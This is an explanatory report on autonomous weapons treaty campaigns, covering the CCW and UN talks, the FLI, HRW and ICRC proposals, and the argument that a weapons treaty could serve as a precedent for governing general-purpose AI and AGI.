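# Autonomous weapons treaty campaigns as a precedent for governing general-purpose AI

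## What is the proposed treaty, and who has campaigned for it?

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and most states now want a treaty that bans some of them and restricts the rest. Human rights organisations, the Red Cross and thousands of AI researchers have campaigned for a treaty, mostly out of concern for the people such weapons might kill. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, shares that concern. It also wants a weapons treaty because it expects one to set a precedent for governing much more capable AI.

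### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives as an example of an autonomous weapon an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. It excludes remotely piloted drones because a human makes all their targeting decisions, though the two may share an airframe and much of their software. The dispute is about automating the decision to attack. Militaries already automate take-off, landing and refuelling without raising much concern, as Jones (2020) points out in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*.

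Missile defence seems to fall under some definitions of autonomous weapons but not others. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) define these weapons as capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention. That definition would seem to include a ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and fires on its own. FLI has left such systems out. The term used in the Geneva talks is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, took "lethal" to imply killing a human. Jones likewise exempted missile defence because its target is not a person. In the campaign literature, "ban autonomous weapons" is therefore a much smaller demand on the narrow definition than on the wide one.

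### A treaty in two tiers

Most supporters now want a two-tier treaty. The first tier covers types and uses of autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second sets limits and requirements for all others. Blanchard and Goussac describe this structure as common in arms control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude such a treaty by 2026. His version would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), and would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

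The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has made the most detailed proposal. Its first tier covers systems whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and systems that target humans directly. For the second tier, it wants to limit the types of target and how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon may operate, and to allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants people to supervise each weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. The quadcopter that hunts people would therefore be illegal, while the ship's gun would probably stay legal, provided it fires only at things like missiles and the crew can stop it.

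Human Rights Watch, the New York-based advocacy organisation, proposed a treaty with three parts in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020). The first is a general duty to maintain "meaningful human control over the use of force". The second is a set of prohibitions, and the third is a set of positive duties meant to keep systems that are not prohibited under control. Human control here means roughly that people understand a system well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. The general duty applies to conduct rather than to particular machines, which Human Rights Watch considers an advantage because drafters would not have to foresee every future technology.

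Those who agree on "two tiers" still disagree about what the tiers should do. Blanchard and Goussac note that the same structure could be used to describe existing law or to create new rules. A first tier that lists only weapons already illegal under the laws of war would change little, while the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change a lot. *The Future of Warfare* (2025), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, sorts states into "traditionalists", who would rely on existing law, "prohibitionists", who want a ban, and "dualists", who want to ban some uses and regulate others.

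### Geneva and New York

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. It entered into force in 1983 and has 128 states parties. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the CCW is a framework treaty designed to leave room for new weapons. The convention itself contains general provisions, and separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. The five protocols so far cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth.

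Campaigners cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as evidence that the CCW can act on a technology that is still emerging, since states adopted it before anyone had used such a weapon. Human Rights Watch, which makes this argument, concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. The difference matters a great deal because few armies had plans that depended on blinding people with lasers, whereas autonomy could go into almost any weapon.

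The parties to the CCW meet every year and hold a review conference every five years, most recently in November 2026. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons between those meetings. States that are not parties to the CCW and non-governmental organisations may also attend the GGE.

Decisions under the CCW require consensus, meaning that no state objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, and any deal is likely to rest on a low common denominator, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) put it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the November conference. The parties settled for talks until 2028. But the consensus rule also gives military powers less reason to leave the talks, since no majority can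 outvote them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries that build them.

The UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, gives all 193 UN members a seat and decides by majority vote. On 2 December 2024 it passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, although Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Perrin, 2025). The Assembly has also taken up matters that the GGE leaves aside, such as human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the risk of unintended escalation.

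But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states. It can vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty therefore have to choose between a forum where Russia can block the treaty and the Assembly, where Russia cannot block it but can refuse to join.

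### The campaigners and their motives

Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, not FLI, started this campaign. In 2012 they called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that select targets and use force with little or no human supervision. Blanchard and Goussac point out that the call was about predicted technology. The autonomous weapons that existed then had caused little public outrage, which may be why governments did not hurry. A coalition of organisations, now called Stop Killer Robots, formed to demand the treaty, and Human Rights Watch coordinated it for years.

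Their case rests on humanitarian law and on dignity. A soldier must distinguish combatants from civilians, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine can do so reliably. Even a reliable machine would still select people by data such as weight, heat or sound. Human Rights Watch argues that killing someone for matching such a profile violates their dignity, even if the match is correct, and that the profile could encode age, gender or race. The ICRC gives similar legal, ethical and humanitarian reasons, with an emphasis on people caught up in war. None of these arguments depends on future advances in AI.

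FLI, by contrast, came to the subject through AI researchers. Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded FLI, was its president for most of the campaign and now chairs it. FLI makes the humanitarian arguments too, but it has also raised concerns about arms races, terrorists getting cheap weapons, and where AI development leads in the long run.

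### FLI's campaign since 2015

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the open letter of July 2015, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). FLI organised it, and Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their main argument was that once a major power started to build autonomous weapons, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and turn up on the black market, because they do not need the costly, hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons do. A second argument, closer to self-interest, was that AI researchers did not want weapons to tarnish their field and set off a public backlash against it. The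 letter contains nothing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories, who included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. A later copy of the letter, published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, so about 15 per cent of the signatories at that point were AI or robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now counts 34,378 signatories in total.

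The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers both autonomous weapons and far more advanced AI. The 23 principles came out of a conference FLI held at Asilomar in California, and the list has 5,720 signatures. Principle 18 reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Other principles concern superintelligence and AI that improves itself, and a separate one asks AI developers not to race each other by cutting corners on safety. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) explains that FLI treated these as two different kinds of race, and it also reports researchers' doubts. Dan Weld of the University of Washington said that the principle had no "operational form", since each side in a race can blame the other and carry on. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that a race should be avoided, but thought it was much harder to say whether it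 can be.

In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. FLI has since made several more films and now routinely calls autonomous weapons "slaughterbots".

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) asked more of its signatories than the letter had. Because governments had not yet acted, they promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Conn's press release reported more than 160 signatory companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. The pledge now has 5,218 signatories, far fewer than the letter, as one would expect because it commits them to something. It includes no way to check whether they keep their promise.

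In the 2020 position paper, Jones called an outright, legally binding ban the ideal outcome and described the issue as an early test for governing AI in general. Jones expected "incremental progress at best" from the CCW talks in Geneva because they require unanimity, and was open to partial steps such as national rules and political declarations.

The Future of Life Institute now takes a two-tier position, set out on its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page. It wants to ban weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control, and it joins the Red Cross in asking for rules on the rest. The shift from an outright ban is mostly a change of definition, because the first tier includes the weapons that Jones wanted to ban, and the second would include the missile-defence systems that Jones exempted.

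The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its methods more than its demands. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Ministers there urged the coming review conference to open negotiations (FLI, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). After the conference declined, Tegmark blamed the consensus principle and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly (FLI, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

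### Why a weapons treaty would not cover general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks and weren't built for a single use. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would barely affect general-purpose AI models, because it would define these weapons by their function of selecting and attacking targets. A model that writes software or answers questions about biology does not do that. Nor does a model that recommends targets to an officer who then decides, although the officer may rely on it heavily. Blanchard and Goussac stress that the Geneva mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. States discuss military AI more broadly in other forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

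The gap is partly deliberate. Earlier weapons treaties protect peaceful uses of the underlying technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals meant for use as weapons but allows the chemical industry to operate, and surgeons still correct eyesight with lasers despite the ban on blinding laser weapons. Human Rights Watch cites these examples to reassure governments that a ban would not hold back civilian research. The same examples also show a limit on how far a weapons treaty could restrain frontier AI.

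It is also hard to say where the military part of a general-purpose model begins. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions it may shape. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, holds that building superintelligence could be dangerous whoever owns it. A rule about weapons that pick their own targets would address neither concern. FLI has therefore campaigned on frontier AI separately, with a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models and a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. FLI counts 134,015 signatures on the 2025 statement, about four times as many as on the weapons letter.

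## Why would a weapons treaty help to govern general-purpose AI?

A weapons treaty could help to govern general-purpose AI only indirectly. FLI's fullest account of how this could work is a forum post of 11 November 2020 by Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded FLI. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre calls the governance of these weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI".

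Aguirre was writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He had the impression that some of them thought autonomous weapons were unimportant. Kyle Bogosian, for example, had argued on their forum that they should put no effort into a ban. Aguirre gave them two reasons to care that don't depend on precedent. Swarms of small drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely. A treaty might be worth having for those reasons even if it offered no lessons about AGI.

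### What the two problems have in common

Autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI) both encourage countries to race each other, and Aguirre thinks such races are easy to lose and hard to win. A country that stays out may fall behind, but if every country joins in, they may all end up in more danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built far more warheads than deterrence required. Governments and armed forces will certainly be involved in autonomous weapons and may well be involved in AGI, and secrecy is likely in both fields. Aguirre adds that early versions of these systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, and that later versions become dangerous through their competence. When either kind of system does harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, and the people in charge may be unable to predict or stop it.

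The closest technical parallel is predictability. Commanders want to know what their weapons will do, but an enemy who also knows can exploit it. Designers therefore have a reason to build weapons that are hard to predict, and when two such systems meet, they may react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Aguirre suggested that AI safety researchers study this problem. One commenter saw no point, arguing that anyone facing a hostile AGI has already lost. That seems right if there is only one AGI, but less so if several rivals each have one, which is the case Aguirre had in mind.

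Still, a solution to one problem may not help with a similar one. Aguirre's post contains four things that might carry over from a weapons treaty to governing general-purpose AI, though it doesn't separate them.

### What might carry over

A treaty would set an agreed limit on what states may delegate to machines. Aguirre wanted states to "draw at least some line, in a globally coordinated way", and hardly anyone wants machines to decide whom to kill. A contributor to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* recalls working on nanotechnology arms control in Washington earlier and proposing a ban on machines that decide to kill, because most people would agree to it. The 1997 landmine treaty is a small example of such a line in existing law. As Human Rights Watch points out, it bans mines that their victims set off but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control.

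A treaty would also be evidence that rivals can stay out of an AI arms race when they want to. Aguirre thought this would set "a very powerful precedent", because each country would have seen that some cooperation served its interests better than competition did.

Weapons talks would also give officials practice in negotiating over military AI, because such talks have to include the armed forces. Aguirre notes that the OECD, the standards bodies and other civilian institutions that deal with AI tend to leave out military questions on purpose, because this makes agreement easier. But the worst kind of AGI race would be about military power, and officials who had only negotiated civilian rules would have no experience with that.

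The last possible reason is that an autonomous weapons treaty is the easiest agreement for military powers to start with. When FLI polled AI researchers on the Asilomar principles, the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons got the most support. Aguirre also cites a poll in which 73 per cent of Europeans wanted a treaty, but admits that campaigners commissioned the poll and that most people know little about the subject. Few companies, if any, were making money from the weapons that a treaty might ban.

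Aguirre proposes starting with slaughterbots because they offer major powers "relatively little real military advantage", but does not address how little a ban on them would therefore show about whether those powers would give up AGI. The United States and China would be giving up a weapon they hardly want, whereas each may believe that AGI would decide who dominates the other. An agreement to give up a weapon they valued would be stronger evidence, but they are less likely to make one.

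The claim that the weapons have few defenders also looks weaker now. One critic warned Aguirre at the time that agreement would get harder as the weapons proved useful in battle. Matt Lerner reports in Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) that the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April and that Ukraine's drones can apparently kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000. Aguirre had estimated that slaughterbots might one day do it for $400. A government that has seen these numbers will want more in return for a ban than it would have in 2020.

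### The argument in reverse

Five months before Aguirre, Jones had argued in FLI's position paper that failing to limit autonomous weapons would make other AI harder to govern. If states accept that an algorithm may decide to take a life, Jones argued, it becomes difficult to insist on human responsibility in subtler matters, such as court judgments and medical care. And if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI.

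The argument about courts and hospitals is weak. Countries have always had separate rules for war and civilian life, and allowing soldiers to shoot people doesn't make it harder for a state to regulate surgeons.

The part about races is more serious, but states could fail to control autonomous weapons and still succeed with AGI. The argument assumes that the weapons are the easier case in every way that matters, and they probably aren't. FLI's open letter warned that autonomous weapons need no costly materials. Frontier AI models, however, need huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are difficult to hide, so inspectors might find it easier to check a limit on training them than a limit on small drones.

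### How far Tegmark makes this argument

Aguirre wrote the detailed case and Jones the short negative one. Tegmark's public arguments are mostly about the weapons themselves. In *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*, an extract from the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark worries about accidents, terrorists and ethnic cleansing. After recounting how Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer, refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, Tegmark asks what an autonomous submarine would have done. Tegmark also answers those who would rather make killer robots ethical than ban them, arguing that it can't be easier to make sure an enemy's robots behave well than to make sure nobody builds them. The extract doesn't discuss a treaty as practice for AGI.

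Tegmark told the technology site TNW (2021) that militarily dominant countries would lose most from autonomous weapons because the weapons are so cheap. The *Future of Life Institute Statement on the Pope's G7 AI Speech* (2024) comes a little closer to the precedent argument. There Tegmark asks for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for human control of future AI systems in the same sentence, but he doesn't present either as a step towards the other. In February 2026, after the US Department of War had given a company an ultimatum over its limits on military AI, Tegmark urged lawmakers in an FLI statement to "codify these overwhelmingly popular red lines into law". That resembles Aguirre's hope for a first agreed line, although it concerns national law rather than a treaty. It is fair to call the precedent argument FLI's, but Aguirre worked it out.

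### Objections and replies

Aguirre's post drew long replies, and Aguirre answered most of them. Two commenters on the forum LessWrong, whom Aguirre addresses as Ben and Oliver, challenged the post most forcefully.

Ben doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for AGI, and thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come out of work on science and engineering or on profitable services. Aguirre conceded that if AGI came from the private sector and governments stayed in the background, the weapons work would be "less relevant and precedent-setting", and civilian work like the OECD's would matter more. But Aguirre argued that nobody knew which way things would go, so it made sense to plan for several possibilities. Private companies have built the leading models so far, which supports Ben's view, but armed forces have not stayed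 in the background. According to Founders Pledge, the quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was largely about Anthropic's policy against letting its AI kill without a human in the loop.

Another worry was that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had for rules on AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill comes in a fixed amount and expected each agreement to make the next one easier, but allowed that goodwill might get used up, as political capital does. Ben then explained that the worry was mainly about goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If AI companies had to follow a pointless and costly rule about military systems, they would expect more of the same and fight the next proposal. Aguirre's answer doesn't really address this version of the worry, which depends on whether the treaty is any good.

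Ben was not confident that a weapons treaty would help. A rule that requires a human in the loop might change nothing, since somebody in an office could press "confirm" all day without understanding what the system was doing. He compared it to a rule banning fake news on social networks, which sounds simple but is hard to write, and he wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign began. Aguirre replied that when experts with very different views met, they came up with plenty of good ideas. The treaty proposals have improved since then. For example, the Red Cross's proposed limits on targets, area and duration would constrain a weapon even if its operator pressed the button carelessly.

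Oliver worried that if FLI lobbied for a bad treaty, fewer people would trust it on AGI, because the same people work on both AGI and autonomous weapons. He thought most regulation did more harm than good, and he saw little sign in FLI's viral films, with their strong rhetoric, that it had considered whether this treaty would too. Aguirre answered that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, and that the treaty should be compared with arms control agreements such as the Outer Space Treaty, not with business regulation. Oliver considered the Outer Space Treaty a mess. Aguirre never fully answered the point about trust, which seems the best of the objections, because FLI describes its weapons campaign as a test for its work on AGI and so has to accept that people will judge the second by the first.

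Another critic thought a ban was the wrong thing to practise if the aim is to develop AGI safely, because it would deprive engineers and officers of a chance to learn how to make autonomous systems reliable. Aguirre pointed out that hardly anyone wants to ban all autonomous weapons, so there would be plenty left to practise on, including defences and non-lethal systems. The objection had some force in 2020, but it has less now that FLI is campaigning for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, because a weapons ban is good practice for that.

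The same critic asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone anything useful about AGI. Aguirre called that the wrong analogy and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Aguirre credited with preventing an arms race and leaving the biotechnology industry with a better reputation than it would otherwise have had. This analogy is better in some ways, because biology, like AI, has enormous peaceful uses. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and still ran a vast secret weapons programme, and the convention provides for no inspectors who could have caught it. Jones cites the convention as a treaty that did good without enforcement, but it looks more like a warning for AGI, where a single violator might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

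### Confidence-building measures instead of a ban

Some people who share FLI's long-term worries would still not work on a treaty. Christian Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, advised donors on how to reduce the risks of military AI, including risks from AGI. Ruhl recommended funding research and confidence-building measures instead of focusing on a legally binding ban, which was the most popular proposal but not the most tractable. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of tests and exchanges of information, make it less likely that one side misreads the other. Ruhl would start with the few states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps two at a time, and worry less about including every state. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament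 research institute, also favours such measures for military AI because they are flexible, and considers a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic.

Founders Pledge funded dialogues between American and Chinese experts before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Lerner credits years of patient work of this kind, but a funder is not the best judge of its own influence, and the two governments may have agreed simply because neither wanted a computer to make that decision. Either way, the two countries that matter most for AGI agreed without a treaty to what Aguirre hoped a treaty would provide, a first limit on what people may delegate to machines.

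*Global, selective, or both?* (2026), a paper on cooperation in AI governance, argues that battlefield drones need a global agreement because they will otherwise spread to other countries and to malicious groups, while other kinds of AI need only a deal among the countries concerned. If only a few countries build frontier AI, experience with a 190-member drone treaty may not apply to it.

### From landmines to cluster munitions

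Much of the precedent argument depends on the factual claim that one treaty makes the next one easier. Campaigners can test this claim on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which came eleven years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The later treaty bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

States had tried to deal with landmines and cluster munitions in the 1970s. Jennifer Erickson recounts in *Changing History?* that by 1976 only thirteen states supported a proposal to ban cluster munitions, and it failed. The campaign to ban landmines began in 1992. The 1996 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited the states that wanted one to negotiate outside the UN, without a consensus rule. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty.

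The cluster munitions campaign deliberately copied the landmine campaign. When talks in the CCW stalled again, Norway led a separate process, which began in 2007. Bonnie Docherty, writing in Just Security (2023), says it followed the precedent of the landmine negotiations. Participants had to accept the goal of a ban at the start, they set a deadline of less than two years, they could vote if necessary, and survivors and campaigners took part. Erickson adds that the landmine treaty made a second ban look possible and gave campaigners a standard they could use to embarrass reluctant governments. Campaigners also described unexploded cluster bombs as "de facto landmines".

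The later treaty also reused wording from the landmine treaty. Human Rights Watch shows that both ban the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons they cover "under any circumstances", and that both ban helping others to do these things. The landmine treaty had itself taken some of this wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

The organisations also stayed active. The landmine and cluster munitions coalitions merged in 2011, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed the next year, according to a timeline from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program (2022). Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said in Global Issues' *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013) that the new campaign would work much like the other two. But the earlier campaigns each left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after one failed attempt,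 while this one stayed for about ten years, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*.

The landmine treaty helped bring about the cluster munitions treaty by supplying a method and some confidence, but it is hard to say how much it helped, and there might have been a cluster munitions treaty without it. The Cold War had ended since the failures of the 1970s, and Erickson thinks this gave small states and campaigners new room to act. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 also put pressure on governments.

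Three great powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not join the landmine treaty. The United States and Russia attended the negotiations only as observers, and China stayed away. None of the three signed the cluster munitions treaty either, as Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs* (2025) reports. That treaty was also weaker, because its drafters won over some of the doubters by excluding "smarter" cluster munitions, which aim better and destroy themselves if they fail to explode. With the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, campaigners insisted on having at least one of the biggest arms exporters on board. Erickson writes that they got the United States by accepting a text that leaves governments much room for interpretation and has no means of enforcement.

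Treaties can influence countries that never join. Docherty notes that the United States, which has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, had used them only once since 2003. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) want a similar treaty on autonomous weapons now, without the largest powers, because they expect the standard to spread. Docherty also wrote in May 2023 that NATO states had refused to give Ukraine cluster munitions, but the United States began to supply them that summer.

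This record is an awkward precedent for an AGI treaty. The method used to ban landmines worked for states that already wanted a ban, most of which had little to give up, and it spread among them. An AGI treaty would need the United States and China, and there is no sign that the landmine treaty made either more willing to join the treaty that followed it.

Some states have recently begun to leave humanitarian arms control treaties. Lithuania was the first, leaving the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, which had 166 members at the time. All five blamed Russia's war in Ukraine. As with the treaties themselves, it is hard to tell whether Lithuania's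 exit made it easier for the others to leave or whether they all had the same reason.

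## What have the treaty talks produced since 2014?

Talks in Geneva have produced no binding rules in more than twelve years. States have agreed on what the weapons are and on some wording about human control, but the United States and Russia oppose the treaty that most others want. Aguirre expected such a treaty to be the easiest first agreement for the major powers, so its progress is a fair test of that prediction.

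### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and held three between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Its main early result was eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and few governments would have disputed them in 2014.

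The work became more specific in 2023, when the parties asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as states that wanted guidelines. The parties gave the group three years, its longest mandate so far, but preferred that it finish before the end of 2025, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands explains in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The work took until September 2026.

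Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as states commented. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state that had accepted a paragraph for two years could still reject it on the last day.

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By March 2026, about 70 states supported the statement.

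### The text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. When presenting it to the review conference's preparatory committee, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the committee's debate.

The report gives the usual description of autonomous weapons and adds that they can cause death. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A weapon is not autonomous under this description if the people behind the attack choose the specific target or specific group of targets. A particular enemy formation that an officer has identified would count as such a group. If the officer only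 enters a category, such as tanks, and the weapon identifies the objects in that category, the weapon is autonomous.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the measures the report sets out for states. States should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much. Most of these measures resemble the second tier of the treaty that the Red Cross wants, but they are worded more softly and have no legal force.

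The draft had been stronger three days earlier. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the draft's provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons, and its rule that only a human may change a weapon's targets and mission.

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft U.N. agreement behind closed doors on the final day of talks, according to a Washington Post report that IANS relays in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says they also removed traceability and explainability, along with references to how states design and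 develop the weapons. NV reports in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) that the two delegations had about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

Diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its position, and that this position had hardened over the previous six months.

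Some of the lost wording was already missing from the draft in January, when participants in consultations complained that it lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some of the substance remained in September. The risk measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, In den Bosch told the preparatory committee. But the report contains no ban on weapons that target people or on unpredictable weapons, though the Red Cross says a ban on the latter had broad support.

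The phrase for human control changed during the talks. In September 2025 states were debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A year later the American delegation praised the agreed paragraphs on "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked for the word "human" to apply to both control and judgment. Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The 128 parties agreed on the text but not on its purpose. Turkey joined the consensus after declaring that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Austria also joined, but called the text "quite below our expectations" and asked for treaty negotiations to start.

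### The General Assembly's votes

Governments' wishes are clearer from their votes in the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2023 the Assembly passed resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, 79/62, passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

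The third resolution, 80/57, passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first two, joined Russia in voting against it. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a further draft calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

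Support has hardly changed since 2024. The only major shift is that the United States, on this record, has moved away from a treaty. That shift may be smaller than it looks, because the first two resolutions asked for little more than a report and some meetings. Still, American support matters far more to the precedent argument than the support of another twenty small states.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

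The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The GGE's mandate was running out, so the parties had to agree on a new one or let the talks lapse. The proposals differed widely, and 日本時事新聞 compares them with the final decision.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
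| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal with majority support | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

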